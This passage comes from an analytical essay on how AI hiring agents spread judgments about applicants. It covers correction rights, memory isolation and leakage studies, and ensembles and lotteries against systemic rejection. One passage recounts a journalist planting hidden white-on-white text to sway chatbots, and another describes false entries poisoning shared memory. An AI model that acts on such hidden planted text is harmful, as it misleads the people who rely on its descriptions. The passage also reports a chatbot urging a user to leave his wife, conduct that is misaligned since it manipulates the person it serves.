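In the United States, Maria's rights are clearest against the background checker, which is plainly a consumer reporting agency. It has to ask the shop about the code, and the shop has to investigate. If the shop finds its mistake, it should correct the information it supplied. Maria can then have the checker notify the vendor, if the vendor received the report within the relevant period. The vendor's duty to reinvestigate depends on the issue in Kistler's case. The FCRA probably doesn't cover the employer's note, because an employer that keeps notes for its own use isn't supplying reports to others.

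In the EU, Maria can ask each of the four organizations to show her the personal data it holds about her and to correct it. The checker must also pass the correction on to the vendor. But the vendor may not know that an employer's agent turned a score of 2 into "weak candidate", and the agent may have deleted the score when it condensed its notes. Someone reading the remaining note would see no mention of misconduct and no reason to connect it with the clerk's mistake.

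A correction is less likely to get through with each hand-off. If it has an 80% chance of being passed on at each of the three hand-offs, it has only a 51% chance of reaching the employer's agent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The false label wasn't lost this way because each organization had a reason to pass it on, while nobody downstream gains anything by reopening a rejection.

Adding the correct facts beside the old note may not be enough either. In the shared-memory experiment by Li and colleagues, agents sometimes gave only the false answer even when memory also held a true entry, and they did so more often when there were several false entries. Maria needs the employer to delete the note or recalculate it from the corrected facts. The employer can do that only if the agent recorded which facts each conclusion came from.

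### Why an inference is harder to dispute

Maria can refute "dismissed for misconduct" with her resignation letter, but no document refutes "low reliability". She could collect references, but the vendor could answer that the label is a prediction and that a reliable person may still belong to a group with a high average risk of leaving. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) mentions the labels "team player" and "introvert" among the allegations against Eightfold. An applicant who objects to being called an introvert has no agreed test that would settle the matter.

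American law requires a reporting agency to disclose the information in a person's file, but this general duty doesn't cover "risk scores or predictors". Separate rules give people access to credit scores used for lending. An applicant could therefore successfully argue that a hiring vendor is a reporting agency, obtain the facts in the file, and still face a dispute about whether they can see the prediction. The employer must provide a copy of the report before rejecting someone, which might help if the report contains the score.

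A prediction is also harder to reinvestigate than a fact such as whether a payment arrived, which a lender can check. A vendor that reruns a deterministic model on the same data will get the same score, which confirms that the software worked as designed but not that the applicant is unreliable. To test the judgment itself, the vendor would need evidence about how similar people performed at work, including some with low scores, but employers don't collect that evidence about people they reject.

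The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar problem in *Nowak* (2017), a case about an accountancy exam. It held that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments were both the candidate's personal data, but that the right to correction didn't let a candidate replace wrong answers with right ones. The right would apply if, for example, someone had mixed up the scripts or the comments didn't accurately record the examiner's evaluation. By analogy, an applicant can more easily correct a score calculated from another person's résumé than one that merely seems too harsh. This limit is reasonable for exams because candidates can usually appeal against their marks separately, but many job applicants have no such appeal.

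A judgment can also be objectionable when all its facts are true. In a lawsuit over scores that The Retail Equation supplied to retailers, shoppers argued that the use of social media data penalized them for their connections with certain people. *Court Grants in Part Dismissal of Certain Privacy Claims, Including CCPA Claim* (Inside Class Actions, 2022) reports that the court let their invasion of privacy claim proceed. A shopper who does know those people has no false fact to correct, and would have to challenge the scoring method on the grounds that such connections shouldn't count.

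The kind of explanation described in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* lets Maria connect a vague label to a specific mistake. If the vendor tells her that her score would have been 4 without the misconduct entry, she knows which fact to dispute and can ask for a new score. Such an explanation helps less when a language model wrote the label after reading a whole file. The vendor can delete the entry and run the model again, but if scores vary between runs, it would have to repeat this many times to distinguish the entry's effect from chance. Asking the model to explain the score is easier, but the explanation may not match what affected the score.

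### When the judgment comes from published text

Some judgments aren't in any institution's file. In February 2023 the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose published a long conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, calling itself Sydney, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft restricted the chatbot soon afterwards, and many articles linked his name with the episode. In *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024), Roose describes how other companies' chatbots later gave hostile answers to questions about him. Meta's Llama 3 produced a long rant that ended by saying it hated him.

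Roose suspected that the models had picked up the association from articles in their training data or search results. He tried to improve his reputation by adding flattering text to his website in white letters on a white background, which software could read but human visitors couldn't see. Some chatbots then described him more favorably, although he couldn't be sure his changes were the reason. He had also planted a claim that he had won a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon, which ChatGPT identified as a joke. If hidden praise can influence what a chatbot says about someone, a hidden accusation might too.

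In 2024 the German court reporter Martin Bernklau found that Microsoft's Copilot described him as the perpetrator of crimes whose trials he had covered, including child abuse. His articles were accurate, and his name appeared beside these crimes only because he wrote about them, so there was no error in the source to correct. Both cases concern what chatbots wrote about a named person, and neither man showed that an employer or lender had relied on it.

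A request for correction may also meet a technical obstacle. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint with Austria's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it couldn't correct the date and could only block information about the person, which would have suppressed accurate answers too. A date of birth is easy to prove, but this one was hard to correct because the model's weights contain no separate entry for it that someone could edit, as they could in a credit file.

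## Keeping each institution's memory separate

Memory isolation aims to stop a judgment from spreading between institutions. This may be better than correcting the judgment after it has spread, which is slow and often incomplete.

### Six designs

Suppose Omar applies to a supermarket chain, and its recruiting agent stores a note containing a fact, "left last job after seven months", and a judgment, "unlikely to stay". He then applies to a hotel group that rents its recruiting agent from the same vendor. The table shows what would happen to the supermarket's note under six designs.

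| Design | What the hotel's agent can read | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stores, one for each client | Nothing | The hotel misses useful facts too |
| One store filtered by owner | Nothing, if the note has the right owner and is marked private | A wrong mark exposes the note to every client |
| Role-based access, where permission depends on a person's job | Nothing, if each role applies within one client | A "recruiter" role that covers all clients exposes the note |
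| Labels for source and purpose | The note, with "supermarket, cashier post, March 2026" attached | The agent may ignore the label |
| Expiry dates | The note, until it expires | The note can do harm before then |
| Facts without judgments | "Left last job after seven months" | The hotel's copy of the model may draw the same conclusion |

A vendor can combine several of these. Expiry dates are useful even with separate stores, because Omar may apply to the supermarket again.

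Filtering a shared store protects private entries only if they are marked correctly. Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, describe a system from Microsoft in which a user can read an entry if it is public, or if it is private and the user owns it. The database applies this rule before it searches, so other users' private entries never reach the agent. But a language model classifies the entries as public or private. In simulated conversations about coding, customer support, education and travel, the best of five models was right 96.0% of the time and the worst 89.5%. At 96%, about 40 entries in a store of 1,000 would be marked wrongly. The system also treats whoever wrote an entry as its owner, so marking the note about Omar as private would hide it from other recruiters without giving Omar access to it.

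The system in Lum and Zhang's *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) has a safer default. It treats every entry as private unless someone has explicitly marked it as shared. In 450 trials with private entries, no agent saw an entry that belonged to another agent. This separation holds only if the system correctly identifies whose request it is handling. When Lum and Zhang used an agent's identifier in place of the user's, the system mixed up different users' memories.

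The label on a stored item can record more than its owner. Ding and colleagues suggest asking six questions about each item, including who may use it, where it came from, and whether anyone can undo its effects. In the 435 works they reviewed, researchers paid more attention to storing and retrieving information than to controlling or removing it.

A label also needs something to enforce it. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a small filter that compares each memory with the current task before it reaches the language model. In a personal agent using GPT-4o-mini, the filter reduced leakage between unrelated areas of life from 27.0% to 3.5%. A filter like this could keep a hiring judgment out of a loan decision, but it would be less likely to keep one employer's judgment out of another employer's decision, because the judgment would appear relevant to the task.

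### How current products limit memory

ChatGPT's business version separates memories by person as well as by company. According to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ business version*, each memory belongs to one account, and users can't transfer it to anyone else, even in the same workspace. They therefore can't transfer it to another customer either. By default, OpenAI doesn't train its models on a workspace's conversations or memories, so these don't reach other customers through later models. A workspace owner can turn memory off for everyone, which deletes the members' saved memories.

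Shared projects are an exception to the one-account rule. A project groups chats, files and instructions on one subject, and everyone who joins can see them. According to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*, a company's workspace may restrict invitations to its own members, while people with personal accounts can invite other individuals. Two recruiters at different companies could therefore use a project to pool their notes on candidates, but only deliberately.

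In its training material, OpenAI gives employee reviews as an example of work that users may want to keep separate from other chats. TechRadar's *ChatGPT Project-only memory is live* describes a setting that does this by confining a memory to one project. Administrators of Enterprise accounts can use role-based controls to decide which groups have shared projects.

These rules apply to ChatGPT itself, but a hiring vendor that builds on a developer's model chooses its own database and rules. Pymetrics, for example, reused applicants' game results across its clients. An employer can't tell from the model developer's policy whether its vendor does something similar. Sharing between vendors is also technically possible, since Johnson and colleagues designed AIM to let agents from different vendors use one memory.

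### Harmless entries that spoil someone else's task

A shared memory can cause mistakes even if every entry in it is true and nobody minds others seeing it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, studied agents that serve many users and apply one user's assumptions to another user's request. In one example, a user asks how many patients there were "last year" and explains that this means the past 12 months, and the agent stores the exchange. Another user later asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, and the agent answers 2 when the right answer is 0.

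The researchers wrote 34 conventions of this kind, such as a definition, a rounding rule or a way of counting. They paired each with up to three later tasks that the GPT-4o agents could complete correctly without the stored exchange, and ran each pair three times. They then repeated the test with a cleaning step: before storage, a language model rewrote each exchange to remove the user's preferences and definitions. If it couldn't separate these from the rest, it stored nothing.

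| Shared memory | Tasks spoiled without cleaning | Tasks spoiled with cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in a Slack workspace | 57% | 6% |
| Past queries to the eICU hospital database | 71% | 33% |
| Past queries to the MIMIC-III hospital database | 60% | 41% |

Cleaning worked well for conversations because the memory held only text. The hospital agent also stored the code it had written for earlier queries. The cleaning step removed a rounding rule from the description but left it in the code, which the agent then copied. The agent copied code more often with MIMIC-III, whose complicated structure made new code harder to write.

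Most of these failures would be hard to notice. With eICU and no cleaning, the agent gave a wrong answer in 98% of them and no answer in only 2%. The rates don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because Yang and colleagues chose conventions and tasks that would conflict.

Hiring criteria could spread in the same way. If the supermarket tells a shared agent that "experience" means paid work, the agent might also stop giving the hotel's applicants credit for volunteering or caring for a relative. The two employers' decisions would become more alike, even though an auditor who searched the memory would find no shared notes about individual applicants.

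A score calculated from an entry that someone later deletes resembles the leftover code, because it stays the same until the vendor recalculates it.

### Usefulness, access and forgetting together

A store that nobody can read leaks nothing and is useless, so a fair test has to measure both. For *GATEMEM* (2026), researchers wrote 91 long histories set in hospitals, offices, schools and households. Each involved about 13 people and 223 messages or events. At 2,218 points, someone asked the agent a question. A third of the questions came from people entitled to the answer, a third from people who weren't, and the rest concerned information that someone had asked the agent to forget. The researchers combined the results into one score:

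usefulness × (1 − access failure rate) × (1 − forgetting failure rate)

They tested six language models with seven kinds of memory. The results below are for GPT-5.4 in the office setting, which is the closest to hiring.

| Memory method | Useful answers | Access failures | Forgetting failures | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 89.6% | 33.9% | 4.5% | 56.5 |
| Search of past messages | 74.0% | 29.8% | 9.5% | 47.0 |
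| Search that applies access rules | 76.0% | 19.9% | 6.3% | 57.0 |
| Mem0, a dedicated memory system | 40.3% | 16.4% | 14.4% | 28.8 |

In the medical setting, access rules reduced access failures from 25.0% to 10.9%, but they also reduced useful answers from 64.8% to 37.1%, partly because the agent refused people who had a right to know. Putting the whole history in the prompt usually gave the best combined score, though it required more computing. Its results depended heavily on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in the office setting, it had an access failure rate of 69.0% and a forgetting failure rate of 64.9%. No method was strong on all three measures across the settings.

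The failure rates somewhat overstate how often agents leaked information. An agent that revealed nothing still failed if it gave the wrong kind of response, such as claiming to have no memory of something when it should have refused to discuss it.

Many real leaks came from indirect questions. In one case, a patient's relative asked whether the patient's chart was the one for dermatology or the one for a sexually transmitted infection. One system classed its answer as redacted but still confirmed that it was the second chart. A recruiter with no access to Omar's file might learn as much by asking whether he was the candidate who seemed unlikely to stay.

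The forgetting test covers only what the agent tells people. *GATEMEM* doesn't check whether the deleted information is still in the database or whether it affects a decision. An agent could pass the test by never repeating "unlikely to stay" and still rank Omar lower because of it.

### What leaks when the stores are separate

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) compares separate and shared memory directly. It uses 265 workplace scenarios in which several people's agents work on one task, such as scheduling a meeting or planning a patient's discharge. Each fact has labels for whether the task needs it and which people may see it. It is possible for the agents to complete every task without exposing anything they shouldn't.

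The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Sol with a strict privacy instruction, in a system where agents send their messages through a coordinator.

| Memory | Needed facts found | Restricted facts exposed to the wrong person | Inappropriate facts used or passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9% | 11.0% | 16.1% |
| A separate store for each agent | 54.3% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| One shared store | 66.4% | 34.8% | 12.4% |
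| Both kinds | 65.5% | 36.5% | 11.8% |

The agents found more of the facts they needed with one shared store than with separate stores, but they also exposed more than three times as many restricted facts. A fact counted as exposed if it leaked in any of three runs, so the rate for a single run would be lower.

Separate stores were barely better than no memory, because the agents still shared information in messages and the recipients saved it in their own stores. *AgentLeak* (2026) also found that internal channels, such as messages between agents and shared memory, leaked more than final outputs (57.8% compared with 27.2%). An auditor who reads only the final outputs would miss most of this. Agents at unrelated employers normally have no such channel, but they would if, for example, their employers let them exchange references.

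Gupta and colleagues trace the failures mainly to the models' judgments about what was appropriate to share. When GPT-5.6 Sol worked alone with access to everything, it passed on only 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task. But it passed on 35.7% of private details attached to a relevant fact, such as the medical reason for someone's absence, and 42.9% of facts that seemed relevant but shouldn't have counted. A stored judgment such as "unlikely to stay" would usually fall into the last group. It looks highly relevant to a hiring decision, so a model may be especially likely to pass it on.

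Across all eight models and three system designs, between 80% and 100% of runs either leaked something or missed a needed fact. Models also leak information when their memory covers only one user. *CIMemories* found that leading models revealed up to 69% of the personal details that were inappropriate to share for a task.

Warning the model helped much less than changing what it read. In a test on assigning work, GPT-5.6 Sol shared 18.0% of the facts that were inappropriate to pass on. Adding a note that certain details were sensitive reduced this only to 16.5%, while removing the private detail ("unavailable from 10 to 11" in place of "oncology appointment from 10 to 11") reduced it to 4.9%. This supports storing facts without judgments, because an agent can't misuse a judgment that was never stored. But someone has to decide what later tasks will need when the memory is written, and Gupta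 and colleagues point out that models get this choice wrong.

A filter can also check what the agent passes on. One such filter reduced inappropriate sharing from 24.8% to about 6%, but the share of needed facts that the agent found also fell, from 97.0% to 77.9%.

### What institutions lose by not sharing

Agents can learn from each other's work. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that pools procedures, such as how to complete a booking on a particular website, but keeps each user's preferences separate. Compared with letting agents draw only on their own user's history, sharing increased the proportion of correct steps on web tasks by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points, depending on the model. The gains averaged about 1.8 points on personal service tasks and ranged from 0.2 to 2.9 points on coding.

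Sharing helped less when users had more experience of the websites in their tasks. It added 4.10 points in a version of the web test where users had no experience of those sites, and 1.30 points when they had experience of about half of them. The benefit disappeared when they had experience of nearly all of them.

Pooling both preferences and procedures gave lower average scores than pooling procedures alone with every model. Agents sometimes applied another user's preference even though a label named its owner and their instructions told them not to, which is further evidence that labels aren't enough on their own. For employers, the result suggests that much of the value of shared memory may come from knowledge that isn't about applicants. For example, a recruiting agent could learn from other employers how to verify a foreign degree without learning what they thought of anyone who held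 one.

Lum and Zhang report a much larger gain from sharing information about a person. With GPT-4o, the average score for using someone's profile was 4.69 out of 5 when agents shared this information, and 1.05 when each agent's memory was private. Their questions were deliberately vague ("What should I focus on next?"), so an agent without the profile had little chance of scoring well. All the agents also served the same person, who presumably wants them to know what is in the profile, whereas Omar has no such reason to want the hotel to know the supermarket's opinion of him.

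Warnings about fraud or danger are the hardest thing to give up. A care home has good reason to want to know whether an applicant's last employer dismissed them for hurting a resident. The shared records that banks consult serve a similar purpose. In the earlier example of an informational cascade, seeing other institutions' verdicts helped institutions screen out unsuitable applicants.

The people harmed are those whom an institution flags by mistake. Suppose 20 banks each catch 70% of fraudsters and wrongly flag 1% of honest customers. Of 100,000 applicants, 100 are fraudsters who apply to every bank, and the rest are honest customers who stop applying once a bank accepts them.

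| | Banks keep flags private | Banks refuse anyone another bank has flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent accounts opened | 600 | about 43 |
| Honest people refused by every bank | almost none | about 1,000 |

These numbers are invented, and the balance depends on the error rates and the harm that each fraudulent account does. But a bank can share the evidence behind a warning ("presented a passport reported stolen on 3 May"), with a source and an expiry date, so that the next bank can check it instead of treating the warning as final. Many of the 1,000 might then get an account. This works less well if the next bank gives the same file to a copy of the same model, which may repeat the mistake.

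False warnings can also enter a shared store. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that any AIM user can add false information to the public entries, and they propose checking facts when entries are written as future work.

### Where separate memories make no difference

These studies counted exposed facts, spoiled tasks and useful answers. None measured systemic rejection by counting how many institutions turned the same person away. The effect of isolation on that number must therefore still be inferred, and it depends on how the institutions' models behave when they start afresh.

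Suppose ten employers assess the same applicant using copies of one model whose scores vary from run to run. Each employer runs the model again if the copies have separate memories, but if they share a memory, the later employers adopt the first one's score.

| Applicant's chance of rejection on one run | Rejected by all ten, separate memories | Rejected by all ten, shared verdict |
|---|---|---|
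| 20% | 0.00001% | 20% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 95% | 60% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Keeping each employer's memory separate almost eliminates systemic rejection for an applicant near the pass mark, whose first rejection was largely bad luck. It helps much less if the model nearly always marks the applicant down, and not at all if the model is deterministic and the employers give it the same application and criteria.

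Keeping memories separate also doesn't stop institutions from using the same outside records. The supermarket and the hotel may read the same credit report, background check or LinkedIn profile, or find the same blog post in a web search. At pymetrics, the shared record belonged to the vendor, so employers who kept their own notes private would still have received scores based on the same game results.

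Keeping memories separate can also make a repeated mistake harder to find and fix. A person can get a shared record corrected in one place, but if ten institutions keep their own notes, the person has to make ten requests, even where the law gives a right to make them. A vendor would also need a log of outcomes across its clients to check for systemic rejection. It could prevent recruiters and the agents that judge applicants from seeing that log.

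## Using different models, ensembles and chance

Separate memories can't help an applicant whom every copy of a model would reject on a fresh reading. That person can get a different answer only if some institutions judge differently, which they could do by using different models or leaving some close decisions to chance. Institutions could also combine several models into an ensemble. This can make a shared verdict more accurate, but the institutions sharing the ensemble would still give the applicant the same answer.

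### What a second vendor changes

Buying from another vendor adds little if the new model makes the same mistakes as the old one, and accurate language models often made the same mistakes in laboratory tests. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a suitable applicant applies to ten employers. There is a 15% chance that something in the résumé, such as an unusual career path, makes every résumé-reading model reject it. Otherwise, each model wrongly rejects it 6% of the time, independently of the others. Any one model is then wrong about 20% of the time. The table also includes employers that set a short work sample, which is wrong 20% of the time for reasons unrelated to the résumé.

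| How the ten employers judge | Suitable applicants whom all ten reject |
|---|---|
| One shared model | 20% |
| Ten different models, all reading the résumé | 15% |
| Eight different models and two work samples | 0.6% |
| Ten fully independent judgments | 0.00001% |

Changing vendors removes only the mistakes specific to one model. An applicant benefits far more from two employers that seek different evidence than from ten that read the same document with different software.

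Employers can also vary their criteria. If one gives most weight to a portfolio and another to length of experience, they will disagree about some people even if both run the same model. Human reviewers add variety too, but only if they read some of the applications that the model rejected, because a recruiter who sees only the model's shortlist can't reverse its rejections.

Different training data can help, depending on what causes the mistakes. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study when several models trained on one dataset can avoid all misjudging the same person. They distinguish mistakes caused by the data, which may include nobody like that person, from mistakes caused by random choices during training, where another run might judge the person correctly.

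Suppose one applicant in 1,000 learned the job through an unusual apprenticeship. A random dataset of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including no such applicant. If ten vendors share a dataset that misses this group, none of them has any evidence about the apprenticeship, however often they retrain. If each vendor instead collects its own 1,000 people, the chance that all ten datasets miss the group is only 0.0045%. One shared dataset of 10,000 people would be just as unlikely to miss it, so more data helps here whether or not the vendors pool it. Cohen and colleagues prove that no training method can avoid the need for more data in general. In the worst case, cutting the chance that all the models fail a person from 1% to 0.01% takes roughly twice as much data.

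When random choices cause the mistake, retraining on the same data can help. Cohen and colleagues prove this for training methods that rarely change their prediction about a person when the data change but the random choices stay the same. Let ρ be the probability of such a change, and let *q* be the probability that one run is wrong about the person, which must be below one half. On a share of at least 1 − √ρ of possible datasets, the probability that *k* runs all fail is at most

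(2*q* + √ρ)ᵏ

With *q* = 10%, ρ = 1% and ten runs, this is 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.0006%, for at least 90% of datasets. But these methods need so much data that giving each model its own share of a larger dataset is usually more practical. Even with a fixed amount of data, two institutions can have a better guarantee against failing together if each uses a weaker model trained on a separate half than if they share one model trained on all of it. Many screening tools are built on a shared pretrained model, a case that Cohen and colleagues largely leave to future work.

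Models can also be equally accurate and differ in many of their predictions, yet still overlook the same people. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Allocation Multiplicity* that an employer with ten jobs and 25 equally qualified applicants has over 3.2 million equally good ways to fill the jobs. In a case study of places in a healthcare programme, they found that the selections produced by equally good models represented the full range of equally good selections poorly, and that the same people tended to miss out. One reason is that the available data can lead every accurate model to rate some qualified people as risky.

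A buyer can check whether a second model adds anything by running it on suitable applicants whom the first model rejected. Jo and colleagues showed that estimates of excess agreement depend on which models and cases the analyst includes, so overall agreement between the two models is a less reliable guide.

Variety also costs money. *Algorithmic Pluralism*, by Jain and colleagues, notes that few decision-makers have the resources to build their own systems. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to help, since a firm that collects new information can find good candidates whom its rivals overlook. This incentive is strong when the shared model misses many good people, but weak when an employer has hundreds of suitable applicants for one post and loses very little by overlooking one of them.

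### Combining models into one

An *ensemble* combines the outputs of several models, for example by averaging their scores or taking a majority vote. Hedden and Raghavan argue that one shared ensemble can match any set of separate algorithms, because it could compute what they would have done and return the same result. It can often do better, because it can use everything the firms collectively know for each decision, while a firm's separate algorithm uses only part of it.

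Suppose three models each judge applicants correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, and three employers each accept everyone who passes.

| What the three employers use | Suitable applicants whom all three reject | Unsuitable applicants whom at least one accepts |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 20% | 20% |
| A separate model each | 0.8% | 49% |
| A shared ensemble that follows the majority | 10% | 10% |
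| A shared ensemble that accepts anyone whom any model accepts | 0.8% | 49% |

The majority is wrong only if at least two models are wrong, which happens 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of the time. The vote makes about half as many mistakes as one model. But it still gives each person one verdict, so if it rejects a suitable applicant, all three employers do. The ensemble in the last row does as well as separate models for suitable applicants, but only because it is equally lenient towards unsuitable ones.

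The vote also can't correct mistakes that the models share. In the earlier example of the unusual résumé, a majority vote of three different models would still be wrong about 16% of the time, compared with 20% for one model.

Hedden and Raghavan tested ensembles in simulated markets with a fixed number of jobs and 1,000 candidates. Each firm's estimate of a candidate included an error, typically half as large as the differences between candidates. Firms hired the best people when they shared an ensemble that averaged all the estimates. They did almost as well with separate algorithms and worst with an ordinary shared algorithm. Averaging 25 independent estimates makes the typical error a fifth as large, which explains the ensemble's advantage. The gain would be smaller if the errors were correlated.

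Separate algorithms may also help firms learn, because firms that share early evidence can all pass over a good candidate who made a poor start. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. In another simulation, firms hired repeatedly from the same 100 people over 200 rounds. Firms that began with separate evidence made better hires than those that began with shared evidence, and learned more about who the best people were. When the firms pooled all their starting evidence in an ensemble, they made better hires still. But the simulation let every firm see how its rivals' employees performed, which real employers usually can't.

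Hedden and Raghavan doubt that ensembles like these are practical. One firm's algorithm might use a personality test and another's might use social media, and whoever built the ensemble would have to collect both for every applicant. To include the judgment of hiring managers, the builder would have to ask every manager about every candidate, which might defeat the purpose of using an algorithm. Running several language models on the same résumé and averaging their scores is much easier, but those models are the most likely to share mistakes.

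An ensemble's individual outputs also show disagreement that the average hides. If eight of ten models accept one applicant and all ten accept another, the first case is less certain. An institution can use that disagreement to decide which applications to send to a human reader or settle by lot.

### Drawing lots near the pass mark

Chance can produce different verdicts even when every institution uses the same software. Creel and Hellman suggest that each decision-maker choose at random among equally good models. In their example, one model misses only Alice and another misses only Juan. If ten employers each toss a coin to choose between the two models, all ten miss Alice only 0.1% of the time, and no employer's shortlist gets worse. Random choice does not help anyone whom both models reject.

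*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) proposes lotteries that can work with one model's scores. In a *weighted lottery*, the institution draws one person at a time, and each remaining person's chance is proportional to their score. Someone with a score of 0.8 is twice as likely to be drawn first as someone with 0.4.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objected to weighted lotteries with a case in which one patient will die without a medicine and another will lose only a finger without it. He argued that it would be very unfair if the second patient won. Jain and colleagues therefore also propose a *partial lottery*, which gives some places directly to the people with the strongest claims and fills the rest by lottery from people near the cutoff.

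Suppose the same 200 people apply to ten employers that share one ranking, and each employer can interview 50 of them. Under a type of partial lottery that Jain and colleagues tested, each employer interviews the top 25 and draws another 25 from the next 50. For simplicity, assume that everyone in the draw has an equal chance, and that the probability that an applicant is suitable falls steadily from 100% at the top of the ranking to 0% at the bottom.

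| How employers choose 50 people | Interviewees who are suitable | Applicants with no interview at any employer |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 88% | 75% |
| Partial lottery, with a separate draw at each employer | 84% | 62.5% |
| Partial lottery, with one draw for all ten employers | 84% | 75% |
| Equal lottery among all 200, with separate draws | 50% | 6% |

With separate draws, each of the 50 people near the cutoff has a one in two chance at each employer, so the chance that all ten reject a given person is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If the employers share one draw, all ten accept the same 25 people and reject the other 25. This loses as much accuracy as separate draws but doesn't reduce systemic rejection.

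Employers could share a draw by accident. A vendor might run the lottery once for each applicant and send the result to all its clients. It might also generate the random numbers from the applicant's identity so that results are repeatable, which would give every client the same draw. A shared memory could have a similar effect if one employer's agent stored "not selected" and another employer's agent treated this as evidence. Losing a draw reveals almost nothing about an applicant except that they were in it, but a reader can't know that unless the record mentions the lottery.

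The lottery redistributes interviews without adding any. People ranked 26th to 50th get about five interviews each instead of ten, and people ranked 51st to 75th get about five instead of none. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one, as Peng and Garg would predict. The 125 people at the bottom of the ranking gain nothing, because the draw only includes people near the cutoff. Someone the shared model wrongly ranked 150th is still left out.

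### What lotteries cost in tests

Jain and colleagues simulated several decision-makers that each selected a quarter of the candidates, using slightly different estimates of the same claims. When most claims were close to average, a partial lottery like the one above reduced the expected share of successful selections by about two percentage points. With more than two decision-makers, it reduced the rate of systemic rejection by over 20%. Larger lotteries reduced accuracy disproportionately.

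They also used records of unemployed people in Switzerland from 2003. The task was to give scarce places on job-search and training programmes to people who would otherwise remain unemployed for at least a year. Among people in the records who had received no such help, 44% remained unemployed that long. When models chose the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk, the figure was 63%. Drawing lots for half the places near the cutoff reduced it by 0.8 percentage points.

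In another version, Jain and colleagues trained 11 models on random halves of the training data and drew lots where the models disagreed. Anyone whom all 11 models put in the top quarter got a place. A lottery filled the remaining places, and a person's chance in it depended on how many models had put them in the top quarter. The table compares this with a lottery of the same size near the cutoff, for three standard kinds of statistical model. The last three columns show the percentage of places that went to people who remained unemployed for at least a year.

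| Kind of model | Places decided by lot | No lottery | Lottery where models disagree | Lottery near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest | 32% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Decision tree | 74% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

Using disagreement led to a smaller loss in every case, probably because it limited random selection to the people about whom the data were least clear. With the random forest, a lottery could assign almost a third of the places with a loss of 0.2 percentage points. A third method identified people unlike most of those in the training data and held a lottery among them for however many places the group would have won. This affected only 1% to 3% of places and led to a loss of 0.4 to 0.7 points, but the lottery could include someone whom every model had ranked low.

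These results come from simulations and past records, not from employers that ran a lottery with live applicants. Institutions have used lotteries to admit students to some public schools and medical schools, and to allocate COVID-19 treatments. This shows that lotteries can be practical when a lot is at stake, but not how they would affect rejections across employers that share a model.

### Firms that avoid each other's candidates

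Firms that share a ranking can also deliberately choose different people from it. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, Baek, Bastani and Chen model firms that see the same scores and can interview only a limited number of people. A person's score is their chance of passing an interview, and anyone who gets several offers accepts one at random.

In one example, two firms can each interview 20% of applicants, whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Anyone who passes one firm's interview also passes the other's. If both firms interview the top 20%, they make offers to the same people and together hire 18% of all applicants. Even a perfect candidate is then worth only half a hire to each firm, whereas a candidate with a score of 0.6 is worth 0.6 of a hire to a firm with no rival for them. The firms therefore do better to divide the top 40% between them. They then hire 32%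 of applicants, and the share of people with no interview falls from 80% to 60%.

The benefit is larger when there are more firms and when each can interview fewer people. When interviews are very scarce, total hiring approaches *N* times what it would be if all *N* firms pursued the same people. In the cases that Baek and colleagues calculated, a central planner could have improved on the firms' own strategic choices by less than 15%. A firm choosing strategically might interview the top tenth and the third tenth of applicants but skip the second tenth, where it expects more competition.

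To do this, a firm needs to know how many rivals are interviewing each candidate, and its own records are a poor guide. Suppose it hires 10% of the people it interviews from one group and 15% from another. To identify the group with the higher rate with 90% reliability, it would have to interview 162 people from each. Baek and colleagues conclude that the hiring platform should reveal how much competition there is for each candidate. They cite several empirical studies in which signalling the level of competition made markets more efficient.

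In the model, firms treat information about rivals' interest only as a sign of competition. Real firms might also take it as a sign of quality and pursue the same people even more, as in an informational cascade. The model also assumes that every successful hire is equally valuable and that firms hire in a single round. If firms that failed to fill their posts could go back to the list, the ordinary approach would waste fewer interviews.

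### Objections to chance

A lottery and erratic scoring both treat similar applicants differently. In a lottery, the employer decides in advance who enters and what their chances are, whereas erratic scoring, a defect in screening software, can affect anyone, including the strongest applicant. Jain and colleagues make a similar point about people, who often disagree with one another and with their own earlier decisions. This inconsistency doesn't give applicants chances that match the strength of their claims, and social biases often concentrate the bad outcomes on marginalized groups.

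Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness calls for a lottery when one person has a stronger claim. But scores may be too uncertain to show who that is, and Jain and colleagues had already argued in 2024 that the apparent loss of accuracy from a lottery may then not be real. Their argument is persuasive for near-ties but less so for a lottery that covers a wide range of scores. In the example of 200 applicants, the chance of being suitable ranged from about 63% to 88% among people in the draw. An employer with good reason to trust those figures would be passing over better candidates. A narrower lottery would avoid much of this but help fewer people.

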